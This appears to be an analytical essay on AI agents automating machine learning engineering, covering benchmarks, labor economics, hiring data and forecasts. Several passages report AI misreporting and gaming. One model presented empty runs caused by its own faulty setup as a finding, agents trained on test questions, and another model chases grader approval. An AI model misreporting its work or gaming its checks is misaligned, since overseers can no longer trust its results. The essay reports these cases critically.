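The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures something similar on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

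The odds of success rose 27-fold in a little over a year, from about 0.026 to 0.7. If they kept rising at that rate, agents' success rate would pass 76% around the spring of 2027 and 91% around the autumn. This extrapolation is crude because it uses only two points, and the later one depends on a single model that scored twice as high as its nearest rivals. The projects that agents still fail are probably also the hardest. But anyone who cited the 2.5% in 2025 as proof that AI was far from doing paid work would have been badly wrong about the following year.

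Epoch AI's test of its own work looks less encouraging. Following up on an experiment that one of its researchers had tried alone in February, the group gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

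A score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, because Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a person had produced them, and somebody has to find the faults before fixing them. In the most worrying case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty answers as a key finding about what the models could do, which a reader who saw only the write-up might have believed.

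In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. The models tended to settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for using AI to check work.

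The way the test's tasks are chosen makes AI look worse than it is. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and the group now partly automates that step. If it keeps dropping tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always seem too hard for AI. A comment on Hong and colleagues' article describes similar faults in the early Remote Labor Index results, where 45.6% of the failures fell below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

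METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks without a clear right answer. Models had to design AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and score philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people. METR had used a similar set of rated arguments to test Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026).

Even so, Newsroom America reports that METR rates the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. A year earlier, models were clearly below it. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs were useful, unless a design can clear METR's bar without being useful. Either way, models seem to be improving at judgment, but there are too few measurements to say how fast.

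### Why checkable work comes first

Much of this unevenness comes from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of scored attempts, so it works best on verifiable tasks. METR points out that developers can train on any task that a program can grade. A test made up of such tasks will therefore tend to overestimate how well models do at ordinary work, unless it is more realistic than the developers' training tasks.

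Checking also helps while the agent is working. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt describes how the agent writes tests, builds a first version, and keeps fixing whatever fails until the budget runs out. A poor decision does little harm because later tests usually expose it.

Greenblatt distinguishes three kinds of work: work an agent can easily check itself, work only its trainers can check, and work that is hard for anybody to check. He thinks performance drops most when the agent can no longer check its own results, and drops less between the second and third kinds. If he is right, what matters most for an engineer's task is whether the agent can get a trustworthy score while it works.

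In March 2026, Greenblatt estimated that AI agents had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas, about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks. He had given agents two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years. With an hour or two of written guidance, they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. The code was poor, and he had to remind the agents which measure mattered and push them to keep going. He expected the horizon at a 90% success rate to be hours or days.

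In his examples, both jobs include some tasks that are easy to check and others that are hard to check. Testing prompts against a good, cheap benchmark is easy to check, as is writing a faster version of an experiment from an exact description. He is unsure about collecting data and building training environments, since a flawed environment is hard to recognize. Most research at AI companies is even harder to check, because the experiments are expensive or take judgment to choose and interpret. He finds that agents' judgment is improving much more slowly than their general abilities. So a prompt engineer's cycle of rewriting and retesting is highly exposed to automation, while building the benchmark it depends on is much less exposed.

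### Meeting the measure and missing the purpose

An agent can meet every stated limit and still do a bad job, without any bug or bad intention. Say the firm receives 5,000 complaints a week, of which 50 are safety hazards. Its limits allow 2 in 100 complaints, or 100 a week, to go to the wrong team, and allow almost no missed hazards. The easiest way to miss almost none is to label every doubtful complaint as a hazard. If the classifier makes all 100 permitted errors this way, it meets both limits, but the safety team receives 150 complaints instead of 50 and starts skimming them.

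People choose a measure because it matched what they cared about in the cases they had seen. An agent that searches thousands of options for a high score will find kinds of solutions that nobody had in mind, and it will tend to keep those whose scores overstate their value. If each option's score is its true value plus an error, and the two vary equally and follow bell curves, then on average half of the winner's lead over the average score is error. A longer search still finds better options, but it raises the winner's error as much as its true value.

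Training can cause the same problem. A model rewarded for results that a grader approves gets better at the work and also at producing whatever the grader likes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. The agents that trained on the test questions in PostTrainBench are a cruder example.

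### Will better models ask or infer?

One reply is that better models will work out what people want, or ask when they aren't sure, as a good freelancer does. Some evidence supports this. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the reasoning model o3-mini met more unstated requirements than the other models, though only 44.7% of them. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* says Fable 5.2 understood at once what Mollick wanted from the keyboard. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a system that got better answers by rewriting users' instructions to fill in the gaps.

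But the improvement isn't steady. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a weakness he thought models had overcome. This is one commentator's impression, though he adds that most of the feedback on the model has been negative. Mollick's requests were also easy to satisfy, because many different sets of games would have pleased him, whereas only a few ways of sorting complaints will suit a particular firm.

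Nearly everyone shares some unstated wishes, like wanting a summary at the top, and models already meet most of these. Other wishes are in the firm's files. The promise to keep letters in-house is probably on its website, and an agent that reads the website can respect it. Better models should handle both kinds, but they can't infer a decision that nobody at the firm has made, such as where missing parcels belong. People also often don't know what they want until they see a result they dislike.

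The agent can ask in those cases, but questions take up the engineer's time. Suppose a question takes four minutes, worth $10, and a wrong guess means redoing a $300 task. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong guess is more than 1 in 30. If a request leaves 20 things open and the agent would guess each correctly 95% of the time, it has only a 36% chance of getting all of them right. But asking about all 20 would cost $200, most of what the person would have charged, and the engineer would be back to specifying the method.

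The agent should therefore ask only about the guesses most likely to be wrong, which requires it to recognize them. The evidence on this is discouraging so far. GPT-6 Astra didn't treat the 22% of empty runs as a reason to doubt its own setup, and Greenblatt's agents often decided too early that they were done. Developers could improve this by training models on requests with hidden requirements and rewarding good questions. Better models will probably ask and infer well enough for most routine requests, but there will still be decisions that nobody has made. Making those decisions is a large part of what an engineer does when talking to colleagues about what counts as an error.

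### What the measurements miss

Forecasters have good data on AI's average success at well-specified tasks, but poor data on rare, expensive failures and on what users want but don't state. These two things often decide whether a firm can rely on a request that states only the outcome.

Detecting rare failures takes very large tests. METR estimates that measuring a time horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, more than the 228 in all of Time Horizon 1.1. If 1 task in 1,000 ends in a $100,000 loss, that adds $100 to the average cost per task, about half of the $205 that the firm in the earlier example hoped to save. Yet even a test of 300 tasks would have a 74% chance of containing no such failure.

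Unstated requirements are even harder to measure, because researchers can score only the ones they have thought to write down. Yang and colleagues collected requirements from existing prompts, brainstorming by a model and an analysis of errors, then had three people pick out the important ones. This method is sensible, but it can't include requirements that a firm discovers only after a customer complains. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to verify, according to Newsroom America.

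When work can be checked quickly and dependably, a forecaster can compare an agent's rising success rate with a break-even reliability of about 30%. OpenAI's agents had passed that level on two-to-four-hour research tasks by October. When an unnoticed mistake costs 100 times as much as having a person do the task, the agent needs to be 97% to 99% reliable, and nobody has a series of measurements at that level to extrapolate.

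## Why capability does not at once become replacement

When an agent passes its break-even reliability on a task, a firm can save money by giving it that task. The firm may still need as many engineers, because engineers also do other tasks and because cheaper engineering may lead the firm to want more of it. Economists study both effects with the task model, which describes a job as a bundle of tasks. In the model, a technology takes over some of the tasks, and workers spend the time saved on the rest.

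Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, use a simple version. The labor a firm needs from one group of workers, such as junior engineers, is

*L* = *mT* / *a*

Here *T* is the total amount of software work the firm does, *m* is the share that goes to the group, and *a* is how much work one person in the group does. AI can raise *a*, which reduces the need for people, but it can also raise *T*, since projects that used to cost too much become worth doing. It can also change *m*, for example when senior engineers use AI to write code that they used to give to juniors.

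Suppose AI doubles everyone's productivity, the firm takes on 80% more work, and the juniors' share of the work falls from 40% to 30%. The firm then needs 10% fewer engineers overall, but about a third fewer junior engineers (0.75 × 1.8 / 2 = 0.675) and 5% more senior ones.

### The part that AI does not speed up

A formula named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl gives the limit on *a*. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

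*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If 60% of a job becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times faster. If 90% of it does, the whole job becomes about 5.3 times faster.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Speedup if AI is 10 times faster | Speedup if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

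The share of an engineer's tasks that AI can do matters much more than how fast it does them, at least until that share gets close to 100%. An agent that learns to do one more kind of task therefore changes an engineer's week more than an agent that does the old tasks twice as fast.

The 47% in the first row is Raymond and Dillon's average estimate for software engineers. They had a language model score job descriptions from 2018 to 2022 by how much of the work was writing, testing, explaining or debugging code. Data engineers averaged 33%. If those shares correspond to hours, AI that did all of this work instantly would make a software engineer less than twice as fast.

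New work can also reduce the gain. If an engineer has to spend 10% of the original hours checking what the agent produced, the speedup of 2.2 drops to 1.8. But the formula assumes that people keep doing tasks in the same proportions, and they may not. Once code is quick to produce, an engineer can test ten classifiers instead of spending a day deciding which one looks most promising. The engineer then spends less time on judgment, even though AI has not learned to do that part of the work.

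### When cheaper engineering creates more work

Suppose a consultancy builds 100 complaint classifiers a year, and each takes 100 hours of engineering at $100 an hour. Agents make 60% of the work ten times faster, so each classifier now takes 46 hours. Competition brings the price down from $10,000 to $4,600, if we ignore the agents' fees. If clients still want 100 classifiers, the consultancy needs 4,600 hours of engineering instead of 10,000. It would have to sell about 217 classifiers a year to keep all its engineers busy.

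Whether it can depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which orders rise when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity ε, orders grow by a factor of 0.46^(−ε), and engineering hours change by a factor of 0.46^(1 − ε):

| Elasticity | Classifiers sold | Engineering hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 147 | 6,800 |
| 1 | 217 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 321 | 14,700 |

So the consultancy needs more engineers only if the elasticity is above 1. That threshold is optimistic because it assumes that engineering makes up the whole price. If half of the price pays for data, computing and sales, the price falls by only 27%, and the threshold rises to about 2.5.

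There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of this elasticity for machine learning work. The number of programmers kept growing for decades as earlier tools came into use, which suggests demand for software was elastic then. But the argument also depends on every project containing some work that only people can do. If agents could do all the work, extra projects would create work for agents and chips rather than for people.

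### Compute, judgment, checking and responsibility

Some of the remaining limits have nothing to do with skill. A training run that needs a day on eight chips takes a day no matter who launches it. Chips made up most of the cost in METR's NanoGPT test, so an agent that cost nothing would have saved at most 30% on a typical run. Better agents can waste fewer runs, but they still have to wait for the results.

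Judgment protects human workers less well, since an agent has already beaten the best of the recruited experts at choosing experiments when a program scored the results. Deciding what to build has protected them better so far, though job ads are only weak evidence of this. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) counts more openings for product managers than at any time in nearly four years, up 75% from the low of March 2023, but actual hiring has been flat or falling.

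The more work AI agents produce, the more there is to check. GitHub, where many companies keep their code, reports that agents now take part in one in three pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier, according to UA.News' *US developer job openings rise nearly 15% despite AI*. If a colleague has to read each change before it goes live, review soon becomes the slow step. Firms can respond by hiring reviewers, trusting an AI reviewer or reading less carefully, and only the first keeps engineers employed.

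Responsibility differs from the other three because a better model doesn't remove the need for it. Large companies limit which employees may change live systems and keep records of who approved what, partly to satisfy regulators. If the complaints classifier overlooks a kettle that burns people, somebody has to answer for the decision to release the classifier. An agent can draft the explanation, but nobody can fire or sue it. Still, answering for a system takes few hours, and one engineer could be responsible for the work of twenty agents, so this requirement protects the role much better than the number of jobs.

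### Rising tides or crashing waves

How quickly the remaining tasks shrink depends partly on whether AI improves at everything gradually or masters one kind of task after another in sudden jumps. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested this at MIT, in Neil Thompson's research group:

1. GPT-4 went through the tasks in O\*NET and picked out those where a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. About 63% of the tasks qualified.
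2. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed.
3. Language models released between June 2023 and August 2025, 41 in all, answered in at most 700 words.
4. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without any edits.

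The survey produced more than 60,000 ratings covering 6,648 tasks. Raters found 60% of the answers acceptable without edits and judged 27% of the answers to be better than an average worker's. In computer and mathematical occupations, 56% were acceptable.

Mertens and colleagues found that AI models' success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer. At that rate of decline, a model that succeeds on 60% of 1.5-hour tasks would succeed on about 53% of 15-hour tasks. The slope they calculated from METR's data is four times as steep and would put the figure at 34%. Newer models also improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. The best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide, as opposed to a crashing wave, in which AI goes from nearly always failing at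 a task to nearly always succeeding within a short time.

The time horizon is a misleading measure when the line is this flat. By the same formula, the ten-point gain made the tasks a model could do at a fixed success rate about 40 times longer. Mertens and colleagues report the corresponding doubling time, 2.7 months, but prefer to measure progress by the success rate. A worker whose AI tool went from acceptable 60% of the time to 70% would be unlikely to call it 40 times better.

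The flat line may partly reflect the method. The models wrote one short text and used no tools, so they never had to keep a long project working. A rater reading a page of text may also miss an error that would have surfaced days into a real project. Mertens and colleagues found that mistaken estimates of task length could explain the result only if the typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5. They think it more likely that METR's tasks are of a different kind, since those tasks usually have one right answer.

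For engineers, the steeper line seems more accurate. In OpenAI's October figures on real research work, the log odds of success fell by 0.46 with each doubling of task length, or about 1.5 with each tenfold increase. That is more than five times the MIT slope of 0.27. The line was even steeper in March, so OpenAI's agents may be moving toward the flatter MIT pattern.

Even a gradual rise in reliability can look sudden inside a firm. If a task has a break-even reliability of 76%, the firm won't use an agent that is 70% reliable, but it has good reason to hand over every such task once reliability reaches 80%. But tasks differ in their break-even points, so an occupation with many tasks would change over several years. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 on most of these text tasks, and they regard that as a fast scenario because growth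 in computing power may slow. The newest models they tested date from August 2025, so their results can't show whether the trend has held since then.

### Whether adoption follows the organization or the technology

In their well-known 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but at the pace of earlier technologies such as electricity, because firms have to reorganize before a new technology pays off. In a related talk with the same title, Narayanan separates the invention of methods, such as the language model, from the development of products that use them and the spread of those products. Each step takes time, and a model's test scores measure only the invention of methods.

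Raymond and Dillon's data provide unusually good evidence for this view. They followed 5,414 large firms that already stored their code with GitHub when GitHub began selling companies a coding assistant, Copilot, in January 2023. Two and a half years later, 62% had bought it. Before a firm's regular contract review with GitHub, the chance that it would buy Copilot in any given month was about 4%. At that rate, half of the firms would have bought it after about 17 months. The chance jumped in the month of the review, when the firm's lawyers, security staff and buyers were already meeting, although the product was no better than it had been a month earlier.

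The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) also note that technology has tended to change occupations gradually. The bureau expects the number of data scientists, probably the closest category to machine learning engineers, to grow by 34.6% between 2025 and 2035. But it assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and it warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster.

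Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms have. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted most earlier technologies. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans surveyed in May 2026 said they used generative AI, but only a quarter of users used it every day. Much of this use is too shallow to reorganize anyone's job.

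The more serious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI companies are the first users of their own models. Their staff can work with a model before its release, need no contract review with an outside supplier, and know how to build the tools around it. Adoption there takes weeks, as the jump in OpenAI researchers' daily use of AI this autumn showed. If the agents' work speeds up development of the next model, slow adoption elsewhere does little to hold back progress in AI.

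This reply holds for capability and for engineers at a handful of companies. It applies much less to the machine learning engineer at a bank, whose employer may wait for the next contract review before adopting new tools. Quick adoption is also not the same as replacement, since people still supervised every kind of work that Anthropic measured.

### Jobs, postings and pay since 2022

Most statistics count machine learning engineers among software developers or data specialists. The few that cover them separately show growth. Postings for machine learning engineers had risen nearly 60% since 2020, while tech postings as a whole were down 36%, according to Indeed data reported by CIO Dive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that demand for freelance machine learning programming rose 24% after ChatGPT's release, while demand for freelance writing and translation fell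 sharply. Both findings predate current AI agents.

For software developers, the clearest change is among those starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed ADP payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month and ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The paper found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

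The gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers in the exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than others. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a drop of nearly 20% in employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6% to 12%. It also warns that firms may later run short of senior engineers, who do the design and checking that agents do worst, because those engineers would have come from today's juniors.

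Demand for software developers has recovered somewhat since 2025. US developer postings rose almost 15% between the launch of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in February 2025 and mid-2026, while postings overall fell 7%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Developer postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026. More than 47% of developer postings now mention AI, Fortune (2026) reports. In India, however, software postings fell 12% over three months, according to Business Today's *Banking jobs jump 52%, software jobs fall 12%* in November.

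Job postings also overstate hiring. Rachitsky finds that engineering openings at tech companies rose 44% after January 2024 while hiring of engineers fell 17%. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Rachitsky takes the gap between openings and hiring to mean that good engineers are harder to find. Employers may instead be posting jobs they are in no hurry to fill, a practice that Brynjolfsson and colleagues note AI can encourage.

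Pay has barely reacted. Hiring Lab's *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update* (2026) puts wage growth in software development at 2.1% a year, the same as in the labor market overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that the adjustment has been in employment rather than base pay.

### How much of the change AI caused

Technical hiring at the firms that Raymond and Dillon studied began to fall in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, as the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates. Even among firms that never bought Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% of staff to 1.8% between the start of 2022 and the end of 2024. Anyone who compares hiring before and after ChatGPT's release will therefore attribute to AI a decline that had already begun.

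The contract reviews offer a cleaner comparison because GitHub and its customers had set the dates before Copilot existed, so firms with early and late reviews should otherwise have had similar hiring trends. A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than one still waiting, and its monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. Hiring of accountants didn't fall, which counts against a general hiring freeze as the explanation. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, which counts against budget cycles.

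If Copilot accounts for the whole difference, adopting it cut quarterly technical hiring by 29% at the firms that the review prompted to buy it. This second estimate is much less certain, because its 95% interval runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. The drop in hiring was mostly in junior jobs with a lot of coding, and hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%. Firms hired about as many experienced engineers as before, but the people they chose had more years of work experience and were more likely to have graduate degrees. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

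Raymond and Dillon then estimated how much of the slump Copilot explains. Quarterly technical hiring fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, by coincidence the same figure. They attribute 10% of that fall to Copilot if they apply only the effect of the reviews, 19% if they count the adopters that the reviews prompted, and 51% if every adopter responded as strongly as those did. Possible causes of the rest include interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom, changes in the tax treatment of software research, other AI tools, and managers who hired less because of what they expected AI to do.

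The payroll study is harder to interpret. Among young workers, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank from 18 percentage points to 8 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for interest rates, remote work and education together, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Education accounted for most of the change, while interest rates alone barely mattered. Education could be a rival explanation, or it could be how AI has its effect, if models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, also allowed for each firm's overall hiring and found that the decline became notable only in 2024. That timing fits AI better than a decline starting in 2022 would, and it suggests that other causes were behind much of the earlier fall.

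Heavy investment in AI raises demand for machine learning engineers because companies need people to build it, so growth in job postings doesn't show that agents are failing to replace anyone. If investment fell, postings would probably fall too, and people could easily mistake the drop for replacement by agents.

Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, and the version of Copilot they studied mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. They expect agents could extend the effect to more senior engineers. They also think firms might start hiring juniors again if the early cuts were based on exaggerated hopes for AI, or if experienced engineers become scarce.

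## Published forecasts and how they have fared

Forecasters have put dates on most of the steps between agents that help engineers and AI that needs no engineers, and some of those dates have passed, so those forecasts can be checked. Nearly all the forecasts are about the leading AI companies, whose staff do much the same work as other machine learning engineers but have stronger models and far more money. The dates are therefore early for engineers who work elsewhere, such as at a bank.

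### Asking a panel

The research group AI Impacts published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in January 2024. For each event, some respondents gave the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen by each of three fixed dates. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and used the year in which the average passed 50% as its forecast.

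The panel gave at least a 50% chance that an AI would download and fine-tune a large language model with no human help by 2028. Agents were already doing this, though badly, in the first PostTrainBench results in March 2026. By November, the best listed agent reached about 81% of the developer's own score on one model. The panel's date was therefore up to two years too late, depending on how good the result had to be.

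The same survey shows how much the wording of a question matters. The researchers gave even odds that unaided machines would beat humans at every task by 2047, and even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and their forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Most had worked on AI for five years or less, and half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

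### Extending a trend

Forecasting automation by extrapolation requires a measure, its growth rate, and the value at which the work counts as automated. The growth rate of the time horizon is well studied, but it is not obvious what time horizon would count as automation. The AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, tries to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, which it defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

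They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. If the uplift is *u* today, its excess doubles every *d* months, and the Automated Coder needs an uplift of *U*, the wait in months is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, put *u* at 2, *d* at 5 months and *U* at 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The inputs are soft, though, and the date moves a long way with them:

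| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis for the figure | Date if the excess doubles every 5 months | Date if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's second trial | Spring 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's private estimate for all research labor | August 2028 | January 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 | May 2027 |

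The group also extrapolated the time horizon and the leading company's revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason for more confidence. It is fairly weak evidence, because all three measures track the same few models and the group admits that it may have chosen inputs that favored its existing views.

### Scenarios and simulations

*AI 2027*, which the group published in April 2025, tells the story of an AI company month by month. In it, AI outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The group's members disagreed about these dates, though people often quote them as the group's prediction. Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was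 2030. A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, but the group accepted that in order to write something they could check against events.

Checking a scenario against actual events gives another way to forecast a date. If events are moving at 75% of the scenario's pace, a step that takes 12 months in the scenario would actually take 16.

The AI Futures Model, the group's simulation, is meant to capture the feedback that simple trends leave out. Researchers use chips to develop better training methods, which produce more capable AI, which adds to the research labor. Each author chooses a range for every uncertain input, and the program runs the simulation many times with inputs drawn from those ranges. The median is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simpler version with fewer inputs and deliberately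 conservative assumptions. Its median for automating 99% of AI research was about 2032.

The model's dates have moved both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's model of that April had, mainly because the group had improved how it modeled AI speeding up research. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months or so to April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

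### Judgment

Most forecasters adjust their method's results. Lifland changed the 2025 model's date from December 2028 to 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. In August 2026, he still thought 2030 was closer to the truth.

Ryan Greenblatt relies on judgment more openly. In the spring of 2026 he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. By full automation he means that firing every human researcher would slow progress by only about 5%. He raised his estimate partly because several Anthropic and OpenAI models in a row had beaten his expectations, and agents had completed very large, easily checked software projects. He had expected the time horizon on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. He also expected companies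 to use much more computing power for training.

Greenblatt warns in Redwood Research's account of the change that these numbers are unstable and that another week of thought had moved them noticeably. His median for a slightly weaker milestone was early 2031, with a 30% chance by the end of 2028. Ajeya Cotra's median for a comparable milestone was early 2030. Both forecasters therefore thought automation would more likely than not arrive later than 2027 or 2028, the dates that got most of the attention.

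### The forecasts side by side

The table's five thresholds are the things people can mean when they say AI will "do" a task: it assists (1), completes the task unaided at a stated rate (2), costs less than a person (3), becomes the default (4), or needs no skilled oversight (5).

| Made | Forecast | Threshold | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI Impacts panel: at least even odds by 2028 that AI fine-tunes a language model unaided | 2 | Happened by March 2026, at low quality |
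| Early 2025 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | 4 | Late |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | 5 | Not yet |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: superhuman coder in March 2027 | 5 | Open |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: automated research intern by September 2026 | 2 | OpenAI says it met this |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: automated AI researcher by March 2028 | 5 | Open |
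| January 2026 | Cotra: 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | 2 | 27 hours, on harder tasks |
| January 2026 | Cotra: 10% chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2026 | 5 | Hasn't happened |
| For 2026 | Greenblatt: AI speeds up AI progress 1.15 to 1.3 times | 1 | Probably too low at Anthropic |
| Spring 2026 | Greenblatt: just under 30% for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | 5 | Open |
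| November 2026 | AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | 5 | Open |

The thresholds are approximate. "Powerful AI" covers far more than engineering, and an Automated Coder could in principle still make mistakes that a skilled person would catch. The table has no dated forecast for threshold 3, the cost comparison that most firms would use, and none of the threshold 5 forecasts has come true.

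### How the 2025 panel did

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the AI Digest panel's median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When the panel forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
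| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The panel forecast the test scores well. Its forecast for RE-Bench, the test closest to machine learning engineering, was almost exactly right, although the model that set the score attempted only five of the seven problems. The panel missed by a wide margin on Cybench, where some forecasters had ignored the trend and others thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast no better than people who expected them later, so accuracy on these tests is little help in choosing between short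 and long timelines.

The panel's worst error was on revenue. Many respondents seem to have assumed it would grow two- to threefold a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Part of the error came from the survey quoting an OpenAI revenue figure that was several months old. Even with an up-to-date figure and threefold growth, however, Epoch AI calculates that the forecast would have been only about $19 billion.

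### Underestimates by careful people

Cotra came third out of 421 on that panel. In January she gave an 80% chance that the time horizon would be below about 40 hours at the end of 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6's result in February changed her mind. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out full automation of AI research in 2026, and she raised her guess for the year-end horizon to more than 100 hours.

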